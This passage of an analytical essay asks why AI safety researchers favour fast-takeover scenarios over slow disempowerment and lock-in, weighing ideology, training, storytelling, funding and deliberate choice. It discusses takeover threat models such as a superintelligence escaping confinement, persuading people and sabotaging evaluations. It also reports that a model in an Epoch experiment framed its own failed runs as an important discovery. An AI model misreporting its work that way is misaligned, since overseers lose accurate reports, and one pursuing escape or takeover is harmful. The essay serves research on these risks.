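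The African governments matter even to someone who cares only about a fast takeover, because their decision determines whether the treaty leaves a gap. The weakest premise is that data centres outside the US and China would be large enough for a dangerous training run. Researchers could check this every year by comparing the computing power of the largest such data centres with the amount needed to train frontier models.

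## Why some futures get less attention

Few people in the AI safety community write AI scenarios set in a welfare office or beside an African dam. Five things could explain this: the community's ideology, its members' training, the demands of storytelling, money and careers, and a deliberate choice to work on whatever seems most dangerous and tractable. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but their predictions differ, so evidence can support some over others.

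| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | People who share the worldview neglect futures that don't threaten its goals, whatever their training or employer | The community takes up such futures once someone argues for them well |
| Training | Futures that nobody has put into equations or experiments get little work | A future stays neglected long after someone has formalised it |
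| Storytelling | Slow futures appear in surveys and essays but not in scenarios | Slow futures are equally rare everywhere |
| Money and careers | Attention moves after grants and jobs do | Attention moves first and funders follow |
| Deliberate choice | People's priorities follow their estimates of probability, stakes and tractability | People neglect futures they rate as highly as the ones they study, or never thought of |

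### Ideology

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people through technology, and Torres regards the next three movements as variations on that idea. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

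*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the case made by Gebru and Torres, who studied statements by leading figures in AI, journalism about the money that connects their organisations, and histories of eugenics. They trace all seven TESCREAL movements to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and find the same preoccupation with intelligence in the movements today. They see the hope of an AI paradise and the fear of an AI apocalypse as parts of the same outlook. In their view, talking about the apocalypse lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future and avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

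This account mainly explains why people try to build artificial general intelligence, and Torres writes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the profit motive is also part of the reason. The account doesn't by itself explain which bad futures people write about.

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Grba argues that a techno-utopian outlook dominates the study of existential risk. The best evidence is a 2002 essay in which Bostrom counted a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential risk. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that stopped inventing things would count as a catastrophe. The definition gives researchers who accept it a reason to study stagnation, but not to study a rich, inventive world that treats most of its people unfairly.

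Grba also points out that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries. This could lead them to neglect some futures even if they share no doctrine, because people tend to notice dangers to places they know. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, works in Europe and gave Europe a role in most of its stories.

The history of the movements in Grba's overview can help explain which futures they study, though it can't show whether their fears are justified. An inherited belief can influence what people choose to study even if the belief is correct. Much of the overview doesn't bear on neglect, including its discussion of the literary quality of science fiction, a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and the fraud committed by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried.

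In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan thinks the acronym treats a loose set of ideas as a single creed. Brennan accepts that it can reveal assumptions shared by people who disagree. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both expect AI to determine much of humanity's future. But many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they are a longtermist.

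Ideology is not decisive, because the community did pay attention to slow erosion after Kulveit and colleagues set out the case for studying it in 2025. Two of them later worked with Anthropic staff to study real conversations with Claude. The Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for research on how chatbots could entrench beliefs, LessWrong carried a post on the pathways to lock-in, and some of the leaders who met in February 2026 wrote memos about it. Grba's claim that existential risk scholars often dismiss stopping a technology as infeasible is also outdated, since MIRI now calls for a global "off switch" and the AI Futures Project proposes a ten-year delay.

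Ideology may still partly explain why some futures get less attention. Kulveit and colleagues described a permanent loss for all of humanity, which the community's worldview already classed as a catastrophe. The community has done less work on the collapse of one country's clothing industry or a tax office that can't leave its supplier. But someone with no attachment to longtermism might also put a permanent loss for everyone first, so deliberate choice would explain this pattern equally well.

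### Training

Computer scientists and analytic philosophers may prefer problems they can state precisely. Suppose a company wants a robot to keep a house clean but rewards it for how clean the house looks on camera. A researcher can write down both goals, train a small model on the second and measure how often it hides dirt under the rug. A philosopher can likewise set out Bostrom's argument about superintelligence as premises and a conclusion. But a parliament's loss of competence has no agreed unit of measurement, and studying it requires knowledge of budgets, law and staffing.

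Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting is similarly narrow, drawing on few methods and disciplines. They recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, partly to find blind spots.

The safety community's mix of disciplines has shifted toward technical work. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong history of the field's research directions, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Slow futures need strategic and historical analysis, but the falling share doesn't show that there is less of it, because the total number of events may have grown. If the total had risen from 30 to 500, to use invented figures, work on foundations and strategy would have grown from about 20 events to 30.

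The evidence is mixed on whether formalising a future brings it more attention. Qiu and colleagues recently modelled the entrenchment of beliefs with an inequality and a simulation, and Sahoo did something similar for the decline of governments, so both of these slow futures have reached AI researchers in mathematical form. But Arthur had a mathematical model of lock-in by 1983, and safety researchers still concentrated on the dramatic kind that superintelligence could bring, which a lack of equations can't explain. The reason may be that computer scientists don't read much economic history, which would be a narrower effect of training. Counting how often safety papers cite economists on path dependence would be an easy first test.

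### The demands of storytelling

Stories are easiest to follow when they have few characters, dated events and an ending. Fast takeover is easier to write about this way because the story can center on a laboratory, a president and a deciding vote. The slow decline of a civil service involves thousands of people and may not happen on any particular day. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* add to this tendency because a participant can play a president, but there are too few participants to represent forty million voters.

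The 2020 survey fits this explanation, because researchers had examined takeover by one superintelligence far more closely than Christiano's slow failure, though they considered the two about equally likely. The difficulty can be overcome, since "Silicon blackmail" and Clingendael's *White flag festival* both tell dated stories about dependence on foreign suppliers. Writing several scenarios isn't enough by itself, since only one of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings had ordinary lock-in as its main harm. People in the field have still recommended more variety. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, argued for judging strategies against several plausible futures because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict reliably.

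Storytelling also affects how likely a future seems. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Adding another step can never make the sequence more likely. People often judge as if it could, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave a higher figure. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made a less probable story more convincing.

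A ten-step account of slow erosion would be just as improbable as one of takeover. The fallacy therefore favours whichever futures somebody has already described in detail, and doesn't explain why writers began with the fast ones. The ending can also be likely even if the full sequence isn't. If only three of the ten steps are necessary for the catastrophe, its probability is at least 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%, provided those three don't depend on the other seven.

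AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that writing a detailed scenario helps expose gaps in a plan. A writer who must say what happens next has to go beyond goals like "beat China" or "develop AI democratically". While drafting a scenario of recommendations for the US government, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. It then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a deal did not exist, so it added an emergency programme earlier in the scenario to develop it. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint in a construction bid, which makes bad plans easier to reject but doesn't prove that a builder deserves the contract.

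The test's result depends on which scenario a planner uses. The AI Futures Project applies the test to laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, such a law does nothing to help OpenBrain decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In a story about a welfare agency that can't leave its supplier, the same law could give the supplier a strong reason to find and correct errors. The AI Futures Project accepts that people worried about other dangers may reasonably still support such laws. But if nearly all the detailed scenarios are about fast takeover, officials who use this test will tend to reject remedies for other dangers.

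The team acknowledges several drawbacks to scenarios. A scenario doesn't show which details matter to the outcome or how confident the writer is in each one. Writers may also overrate a future because they have pictured it vividly. The team's answer is to publish supplements and write many different scenarios. The supplements have only partly worked. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* complains that many readers missed the supplements, which contain the research behind the story. Kokotajlo told a reader that his median date had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030 or 2032. The reader replied that 2027 had become the project's "claim to fame".

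Another reader of the AI Futures Project noticed that every concrete scenario also specifies, without discussion, who may make decisions and who can overrule them. Writers who need a quick decision will usually give it to a president or a small committee. They then leave out courts, parliaments and coalitions of smaller countries for the sake of the plot, even if they think those bodies matter.

### Money and careers

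Several recent figures show how much money goes to AI safety and what kind of work it pays for:

- Coefficient Giving recorded $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of this, or about $19 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million to all causes in 2025, and 86% of this, or roughly $29 million, went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the fund used to support a wider range of causes, including reducing the risk of nuclear war.
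- The technical research organisation FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among its main supporters, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced.
- Coefficient Giving gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025. The LessWrong edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not establish how much of its unpublished giving went to AI safety.

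These amounts overlap because two of the funders also support FAR.AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, warns that its tables have the same problem.

The funding figures sort grants by cause or method, so they don't show which futures the money is for. A benchmark that tests whether a model can copy itself to another server would help against fast takeover, while one that tests whether a model makes users less willing to trust their own judgement would help against slow erosion. Both would count as evaluations, so the totals also can't show whether funders increased their support for work on slow erosion after 2025.

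Funding could still influence what researchers study through its effect on their careers. A young researcher with a one-year grant can build a benchmark, publish it and apply for the next grant. Someone who plans to follow a ministry for ten years to see whether its staff lose their skills will have little to show when a one-year grant ends. This is plausible, but showing that it changes what people study would take data on applications, rejections and careers.

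Funders may also be following events. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes the fund's concentration on AI to advances in the technology. Few of the safety leaders polled in February 2026 put technical research among the sub-fields that most needed more resources. That could mean funders and leaders disagree, or that leaders thought technical research already had enough money. Comparing when grants and papers on slow erosion first appeared would help show whether funding leads the field or follows it.

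### Deliberate choice and failures of imagination

The simplest explanation is that researchers considered the slow futures and decided that others were more urgent. The February 2026 poll gives this some support, because the respondents who wanted more work on takeover by misaligned AI tended to be those who expected artificial general intelligence soon. Their priorities matched their beliefs about the facts, as Brennan's argument would predict. But people who are drawn to stories of fast takeover may also find early dates more convincing.

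The 2020 survey is harder to reconcile with deliberate choice, unless researchers thought the futures they had studied less were also less tractable. There is also some evidence that the field never imagined certain futures, in which case it couldn't have deliberately set them aside.

The 2024 LessWrong post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* discussed what its author and others had failed to foresee. One example was the public's reaction to ChatGPT, which made strong AI policies easier to propose. Another was how widely companies would release AI. Early discussions of AI risk spent a lot of time on whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, but companies connected their models to the internet and sold access to them.

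The post compares this to a mistake its author made about COVID-19, which was to expect much larger differences between countries with and without lockdowns. Many people stayed at home without an order once they read about crowded hospitals or knew someone who was ill. The author's forecasts had followed a narrow measure, such as infections or AI capabilities, and assumed that everyone's behaviour would stay the same. This produced an "incongruent" future, for example one in which hospitals and restaurants are both full.

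Most of what the author missed was social and commercial, which fits the critics' view of the field's blind spots. One commenter coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how people react to danger. The bias can also distort accounts of slow erosion, and it resembles Jedlička's objection that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. Another commenter thought the field had overlooked how much cheap, mediocre AI people would use. AI art could be clearly worse than the best human art and still spread everywhere because it costs almost nothing. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's institute had concentrated on the *last* AI, the one that makes further human invention unnecessary.

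The claim that nobody had foreseen wide release was too strong. A commenter pointed to a 2015 paper in which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued that financial incentives would lead companies to release even systems designed for confinement. Sotala developed the point in a later book chapter. Another reader had bought the book and read a good part of it, but never got to that chapter. Many people hadn't considered this future even though it had been described in print, so searching for a single published example can lead us to underestimate how neglected a future is.

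The post recommends more detailed scenarios as a remedy. Someone describing a week of daily life in a city with full hospitals would probably notice that its restaurants should be empty. Writers can therefore correct some of the omissions that storytelling causes by describing ordinary people as well as presidents.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Attention to a future can also change how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues call this *reflexivity* and illustrate it with Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips. Chip companies then adopted the trend as a target, because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a forecast of rapid AI progress can attract money and talented people, who then speed up progress.

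Writing about a future can affect who studies it and whether it happens, so a small initial imbalance in attention could become a large one. Suppose a well-written takeover scenario brings ten new researchers into the field. They will probably work on takeover, and some will write the next scenarios. A future that nobody has written about attracts no new researchers, and officials don't prepare for it, which may make it more likely. If governments instead prevent a takeover because they read about it, critics may later conclude that the danger was never real. The field's record of correct and incorrect warnings will therefore be a poor guide to which futures deserved attention.

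Forecasters also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten forecasters each make a typical error of five years. The typical error of their average is 5/√10, or about 1.6 years, if their errors are independent, but about 3.7 years if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Even averaging a thousand forecasters with errors this correlated could not reduce the typical error below 3.5 years.

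In their review, Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they describe as independent methods. The methods differ, but the people who use them may read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues, which would weaken the signal. Most of the influential forecasting models also come from one person or team, and outsiders haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results.

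Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own review shows how hard that is, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for feedback, but also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about rapid transformation. None of this shows bias, and consulting people who disagree is a sensible precaution.

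### How to test what remains

The evidence shows that ideology alone can't explain why some futures get less attention. It partly supports two other explanations, storytelling and deliberate choice. The effects of training and money are largely untested, as is the weaker version of the ideological explanation.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give teams of computer scientists, historians and lawyers the same facts about AI, the same pay and the same deadline. Half of the teams would write a story and half would list the dangers that a government should monitor. If slow erosion appeared in the lists but not in the stories, the story format would explain its absence. If its appearance depended more on whether the team included historians, training would be a better explanation. The researchers would also need to record participants' views on longtermism,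 since people with different training may hold different values.

The influence of ideology needs a different test, because people who disagree about values often disagree about facts too. Researchers could describe several bad futures and tell everyone to assume that each has the same probability, number of people harmed, duration and benefit from extra research. Longtermists and critics of longtermism would then divide an imaginary $100 million among these futures. If longtermists still gave much less to a future in which people lost their influence but technology kept advancing, their estimates of danger and tractability could not explain the difference.

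## The case for concentrating on fast takeover, and what would decide it

A community can have good reasons for its priorities even if money, training and storytelling also influenced them. The best defence of concentrating on fast takeover accepts that slow erosion and ordinary lock-in could do great harm. It holds that one more researcher would still prevent more harm by working on takeover, and it rests on four premises:

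- *Speed*. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years. A loss of influence that takes thirty years would have no time to unfold before then.
- *Irreversibility*. Nobody can undo a successful takeover, whereas people can notice slow harms and correct them, as they eventually did with Horizon.
- *Division of labour*. The field has only about a thousand people. Economists, lawyers and trade unions already deal with jobs, contracts and monopolies, but few of them will check whether a model is hiding its goals.
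- *Definite problems*. Takeover scenarios give researchers something to build or measure, such as a test that catches a model sabotaging its own evaluation.

The premises partly depend on one another. If superintelligence were thirty years away, the field could grow tenfold before it arrived, and today's shortage of people would be a weaker reason not to work on slow futures.

### How fast AI is improving

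Most people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 underestimated how fast it would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

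Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Research mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. Todd had expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult exercises, and partly for that reason had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. This matters for the speed premise because AI can't take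 over AI research unless it can have new ideas.

*AI 2027* was more accurate than most forecasts, though it overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

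How much later depends heavily on the shape of the curve. One of the models behind *AI 2027* used the *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The model started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes that would double in 4.5 months. In one version, every later doubling also took 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so that *n* doublings took

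4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months.

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. One critic pointed out that, in the model, AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still have produced superhuman coders before the end of 2029. The modellers had also treated the 10% as certain. Lifland changed this in a later version.

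We can't yet tell from the results which version is better. According to Todd, AI reached a horizon of three hours in April 2026. Going from 15 minutes to three hours should take about 16 months if the doubling time is constant and 14 months if it shrinks, and both are close to what happened. The forecasts differ much more after that, because going from three hours to a month of full-time work would take another 26 months with a constant doubling time and another 14 with a shrinking one.

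A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow AI research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 200,000 AI coders make a company's research five times as fast in March 2027. An early reviewer in Inference Magazine calculated that the company would have only 25 advanced chips per coder for experiments. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes, and each test can take days or weeks. The reviewer expected the coders to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast.

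The same reviewer thought that the scenario's revenue forecasts were far too high, and that AI companies would therefore have less money for chips than it assumed. That objection was wrong. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. *AI 2027* forecast revenue of $38 billion for its leading company for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. The objection about experiments is unresolved, and only AI companies have the data to test it.

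### High scores and smaller effects

The paid consultant who criticised drafts of *AI 2040* thinks test results are a poor guide to how soon AI will transform the world. Someone in 2010 who saw the scores of today's models would probably have expected AIs to hold great political power, make far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or at least eliminate a large share of office jobs. The consultant wrote in July 2026 that none of this had happened. The results in mathematics have since weakened the claim about science, but Todd agrees that AI had had no large effect on GDP or employment by October.

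The consultant suggests three possible reasons for the gap:

- AI may rely more on memory than people do, so it performs best on tasks that resemble its training data.
- Slow steps elsewhere in a business may hold up the work that AI has made faster.
- Many clever workers can fail to build on one another's results. The consultant's example is psychology, where decades of work by able people produced many findings that other researchers could not repeat.

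The consultant considers the last reason the most likely and expects AI companies to gain power gradually. On this view, control over AI in 10 to 20 years will matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That change would be extremely fast by historical standards but much slower than the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had not accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He has published predictions about AI's effects on society since 2021. He admits he overestimated AI-powered persuasion, but AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth have exceeded his forecasts. He also objected to the idea that AI has had little real-world effect, because AI companies already use it to speed up their own research, which he called "probably the most important kind of impact".

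Another commenter thought the gap was partly an illusion. Someone who knew that AI in 2026 could reliably do three-hour software tasks might well have predicted about $100 billion in revenue from coding, roughly what happened. People had expected more of AI that scored highly in mathematics competitions and general-knowledge tests because they didn't realise that a fairly narrow system could do so. The consultant answered that today's models aren't narrow by the standards of ten years ago. They do well on almost every old test of language and vision but are still far from taking over the world, and models that do well on the next decade's tests could be far from it too.

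The most useful evidence on this point comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested models on its own employees' work. In the first large round of tests, six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

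Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, though no task was fully automated.

That pattern could make AI's economic effects seem small until they grow very quickly. A report that meets 82% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the failures, but once AI meets all of them, the person may have nothing left to do. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task from the tests because AI usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

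The gap between scores and effects matters less for a fast takeover, which could begin inside one AI company while most hospitals and ministries still worked as they do today. Slow erosion requires these institutions to adopt AI, so slow adoption would delay it. Evidence of slow adoption is therefore a poor argument for moving researchers from takeover to erosion. Evidence that AI does badly at open-ended research would be a better argument, because a fast takeoff depends on AI doing that research well.

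Slow futures remain possible even if timelines are short. Someone who gives fast takeover a 10% chance still has to consider the other 90% of futures. In many of them, superintelligence arrives, obeys its owners and makes most human work unnecessary. People could then lose their influence over governments and markets within a few years, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues describe. Short timelines are a reason to work on takeover first, but people may still be unprepared for what happens if that work succeeds.

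### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the best-known alternative to the speed premise in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed society without having plans of their own. They present the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

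Their prediction separates the invention of a method from its use. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use language models as an example of invention. Innovation then turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor. In diffusion, individuals first use the editors to make simple apps, and later people and organisations adapt to what the product can do. Each stage takes time, and a test of a model doesn't show whether a product based on it is useful. Epoch's results fit this account well.

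Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people are powerful mostly because of their tools, and can control AI by many means besides alignment. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists audits, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. According to the summary, Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience over restricting who can use powerful models, because restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure.

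In September 2025 they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which describes it as one worldview opposed to another. They were surprised that interest in it had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They write that someone who changes their view of AI's whole future because of one product probably had little evidence to begin with. The same caution applies to anyone who abandoned their view after one spectacular month in mathematics. But Todd found that forecasters had underestimated AI on many measures for a year and a half, which is harder to dismiss.

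*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes that gradual effects imply continuity with past technologies. A change can be gradual and still have no useful precedent. Grey squirrels took more than a century to spread through Britain, but they displaced the native red squirrel from most of England. The reply nevertheless accepts that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right. It also concludes that the West must keep control of AI's direction, so rejecting the "normal" view can lead back to the race.

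If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, fast takeover is much less likely than the safety community thinks. Gradual disempowerment also becomes less likely, because Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI could eventually replace people in nearly every task, which no normal technology has done. Of the neglected futures, ordinary lock-in is the one this view gives us the most reason to work on. Railways and telephone networks were normal technologies, and they left many customers dependent on a single company.

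### Which slow harms leave people able to correct them?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse the claim that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence: they could decide not to build it, keep control of its chips and electricity, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the chances after its creation would help much, because a superintelligence could, for example, earn money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. Their analysis supports the premise that a takeover is irreversible, and implies that the decision whether to build superintelligence is the most important one.

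Slow harms offer many more chances for correction, but some also reduce people's ability to use those chances. To correct a harm, people must notice it, have the power to force a change, and be able to manage without the system that causes it. The table gives a rough judgement for six cases.

| Harm | Can people notice it? | Can they force a change? | Can they manage without the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
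| Biased hiring software | Yes, if someone audits it | Yes, in court | Yes |
| Faulty accounting software, such as Horizon | Yes, but proof took many years | Yes, through courts and Parliament | Only with difficulty |
| A poor country's loss of call-centre work | Yes | Barely, because the customers are abroad | Only if it finds new exports |
| Chatbots that repeat their users' beliefs | Poorly, because most people seem to agree | Yes | Yes |
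| A state that lives on AI profits | Yes | Less every year | Less every year |
| Fast takeover | Perhaps too late | No | No |

The irreversibility premise holds for the hiring software and mostly holds for Horizon, though the correction came too late for many victims. It fails for the state funded by AI profits, because citizens lose their bargaining power as the harm grows.

If a society has a 10% chance every year of correcting some harm, its chance of doing so within 20 years is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%, and it approaches certainty after that. If the yearly chance instead starts at 10% but falls by a fifth every year, because people lose leverage and skills, the chance of a correction within 20 years is only about 40%, and waiting longer adds almost nothing. In the first year, both societies look equally capable of correcting the harm.

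A 40% chance of recovery is much better than the chance of recovering from a takeover, as a defender of the present focus can answer, but it makes slow erosion less dangerous by a factor of less than two, assuming the final outcomes are equally bad. The difference between the two societies also shows that the work would do most good early, while the chance of correction is still high.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

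The division-of-labour premise is that other people will deal with slow harms if the safety community doesn't. Critics reply that the community makes it harder for them to do so, because talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

Swoboda and colleagues break this *distraction argument* into four claims. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

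Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics stayed steady or grew while concern about existential risk was rising. They accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination without making a takeover less likely.

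The analysis calls for some caution. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and it's impossible to tell from a handful of laws what politicians would have passed if nobody had warned them about extinction.

Experiments can answer such questions better, at least for the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. In all three experiments, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

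This is good evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make the public forget other dangers. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a foundation has to divide a limited budget between dangers, while a person can worry about one without worrying less about another. A closer test would have officials or grant-makers read the headlines and then divide a fixed budget among, for example, detecting deceptive models, correcting biased ones and preserving the skills of civil servants.

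Even if nobody is distracted, researchers in every field may still overlook the slow futures. AI ethics researchers concentrate on current harms from AI. Labour economists study wages and rarely ask whether a parliament will still respond to people who no longer earn them. People outside the safety community are most likely to deal with ordinary lock-in, since competition lawyers and procurement officials already understand contracts and monopolies. They are much less likely to deal with a permanent loss of human influence, because no established profession is responsible for it.

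### What one more researcher is worth

The value of more work on a danger depends partly on how many people already do it. The first researchers tend to find the easiest improvements, and later ones have to look harder. Economists often represent such diminishing returns with a logarithm. If *w* people work on a problem and *k* is its tractability, their total progress is *k* × ln *w*. One more worker then adds about *k*/*w*. If *p* is the probability of the danger and the stakes are equal, the value of that worker is proportional to

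*p* × *k* / *w*

Suppose fast takeover has a 10% probability and 1,000 people working on it, while slow erosion has a 5% probability and 50 people. These numbers are illustrative, since the available headcounts don't sort people by the future they have in mind. One more worker is worth 0.0001*k* on takeover (0.10/1,000 times *k*) and 0.001*k* on erosion (0.05/50 times *k*). This split is right only if fast takeover is ten times as tractable. If the two are equally tractable, the best split of the 1,050 people is proportional to the probabilities, with 700 on takeover and 350 on erosion.

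| Change to the example | How many times as tractable takeover must be |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 |
| Fast takeover has a probability of 30% | 3.3 |
| Fast takeover has a probability of 2% | 50 |
| Slow erosion has a probability of 1% | 2 |
| Slow erosion has a probability of 0.5% | 1 |
| 200 people work on slow erosion | 2.5 |
| Slow erosion is half as bad | 5 |

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Someone who expects a takeoff in 2028 might accept the 30% in the second row, and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might choose the 2% in the third. But if the two problems are equally tractable, takeover has to be twenty times as likely as slow erosion for the present split to be right.

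The logarithm probably exaggerates the advantage of small fields. It makes the first worker on any subject almost infinitely valuable, even though useful knowledge often exists outside the field. If work elsewhere in universities and government is worth 100 extra people on each problem, the value of another worker is *p* × *k* / (*w* + 100), and fast takeover has to be only about 3.7 times as tractable. The logarithm can also be wrong in the other direction, since a new subject may need a few dozen people before anyone can review papers, train students or repeat an experiment.

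These figures also apply only to moving small numbers of people. If the two problems were equally tractable, moving 50 people from takeover to erosion would gain almost seven times as much benefit as it would lose. Moving another 50 would gain less than four times as much as it would lose. A critic can therefore argue for doubling or tripling the work on slow erosion without claiming that most of the community should switch to it.

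Timing may be the best remaining argument for the present split. If a takeover would come within five years and slow erosion would take twenty-five to become irreversible, researchers could work on takeover now and on erosion later, when they might have much better AI to help them. But governments are already signing contracts for AI and training staff to use it, and some of those choices will be expensive to reverse in five years. Relying on AI to work out how people can keep their influence over AI would also be a form of the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

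### Is takeover easier to work on?

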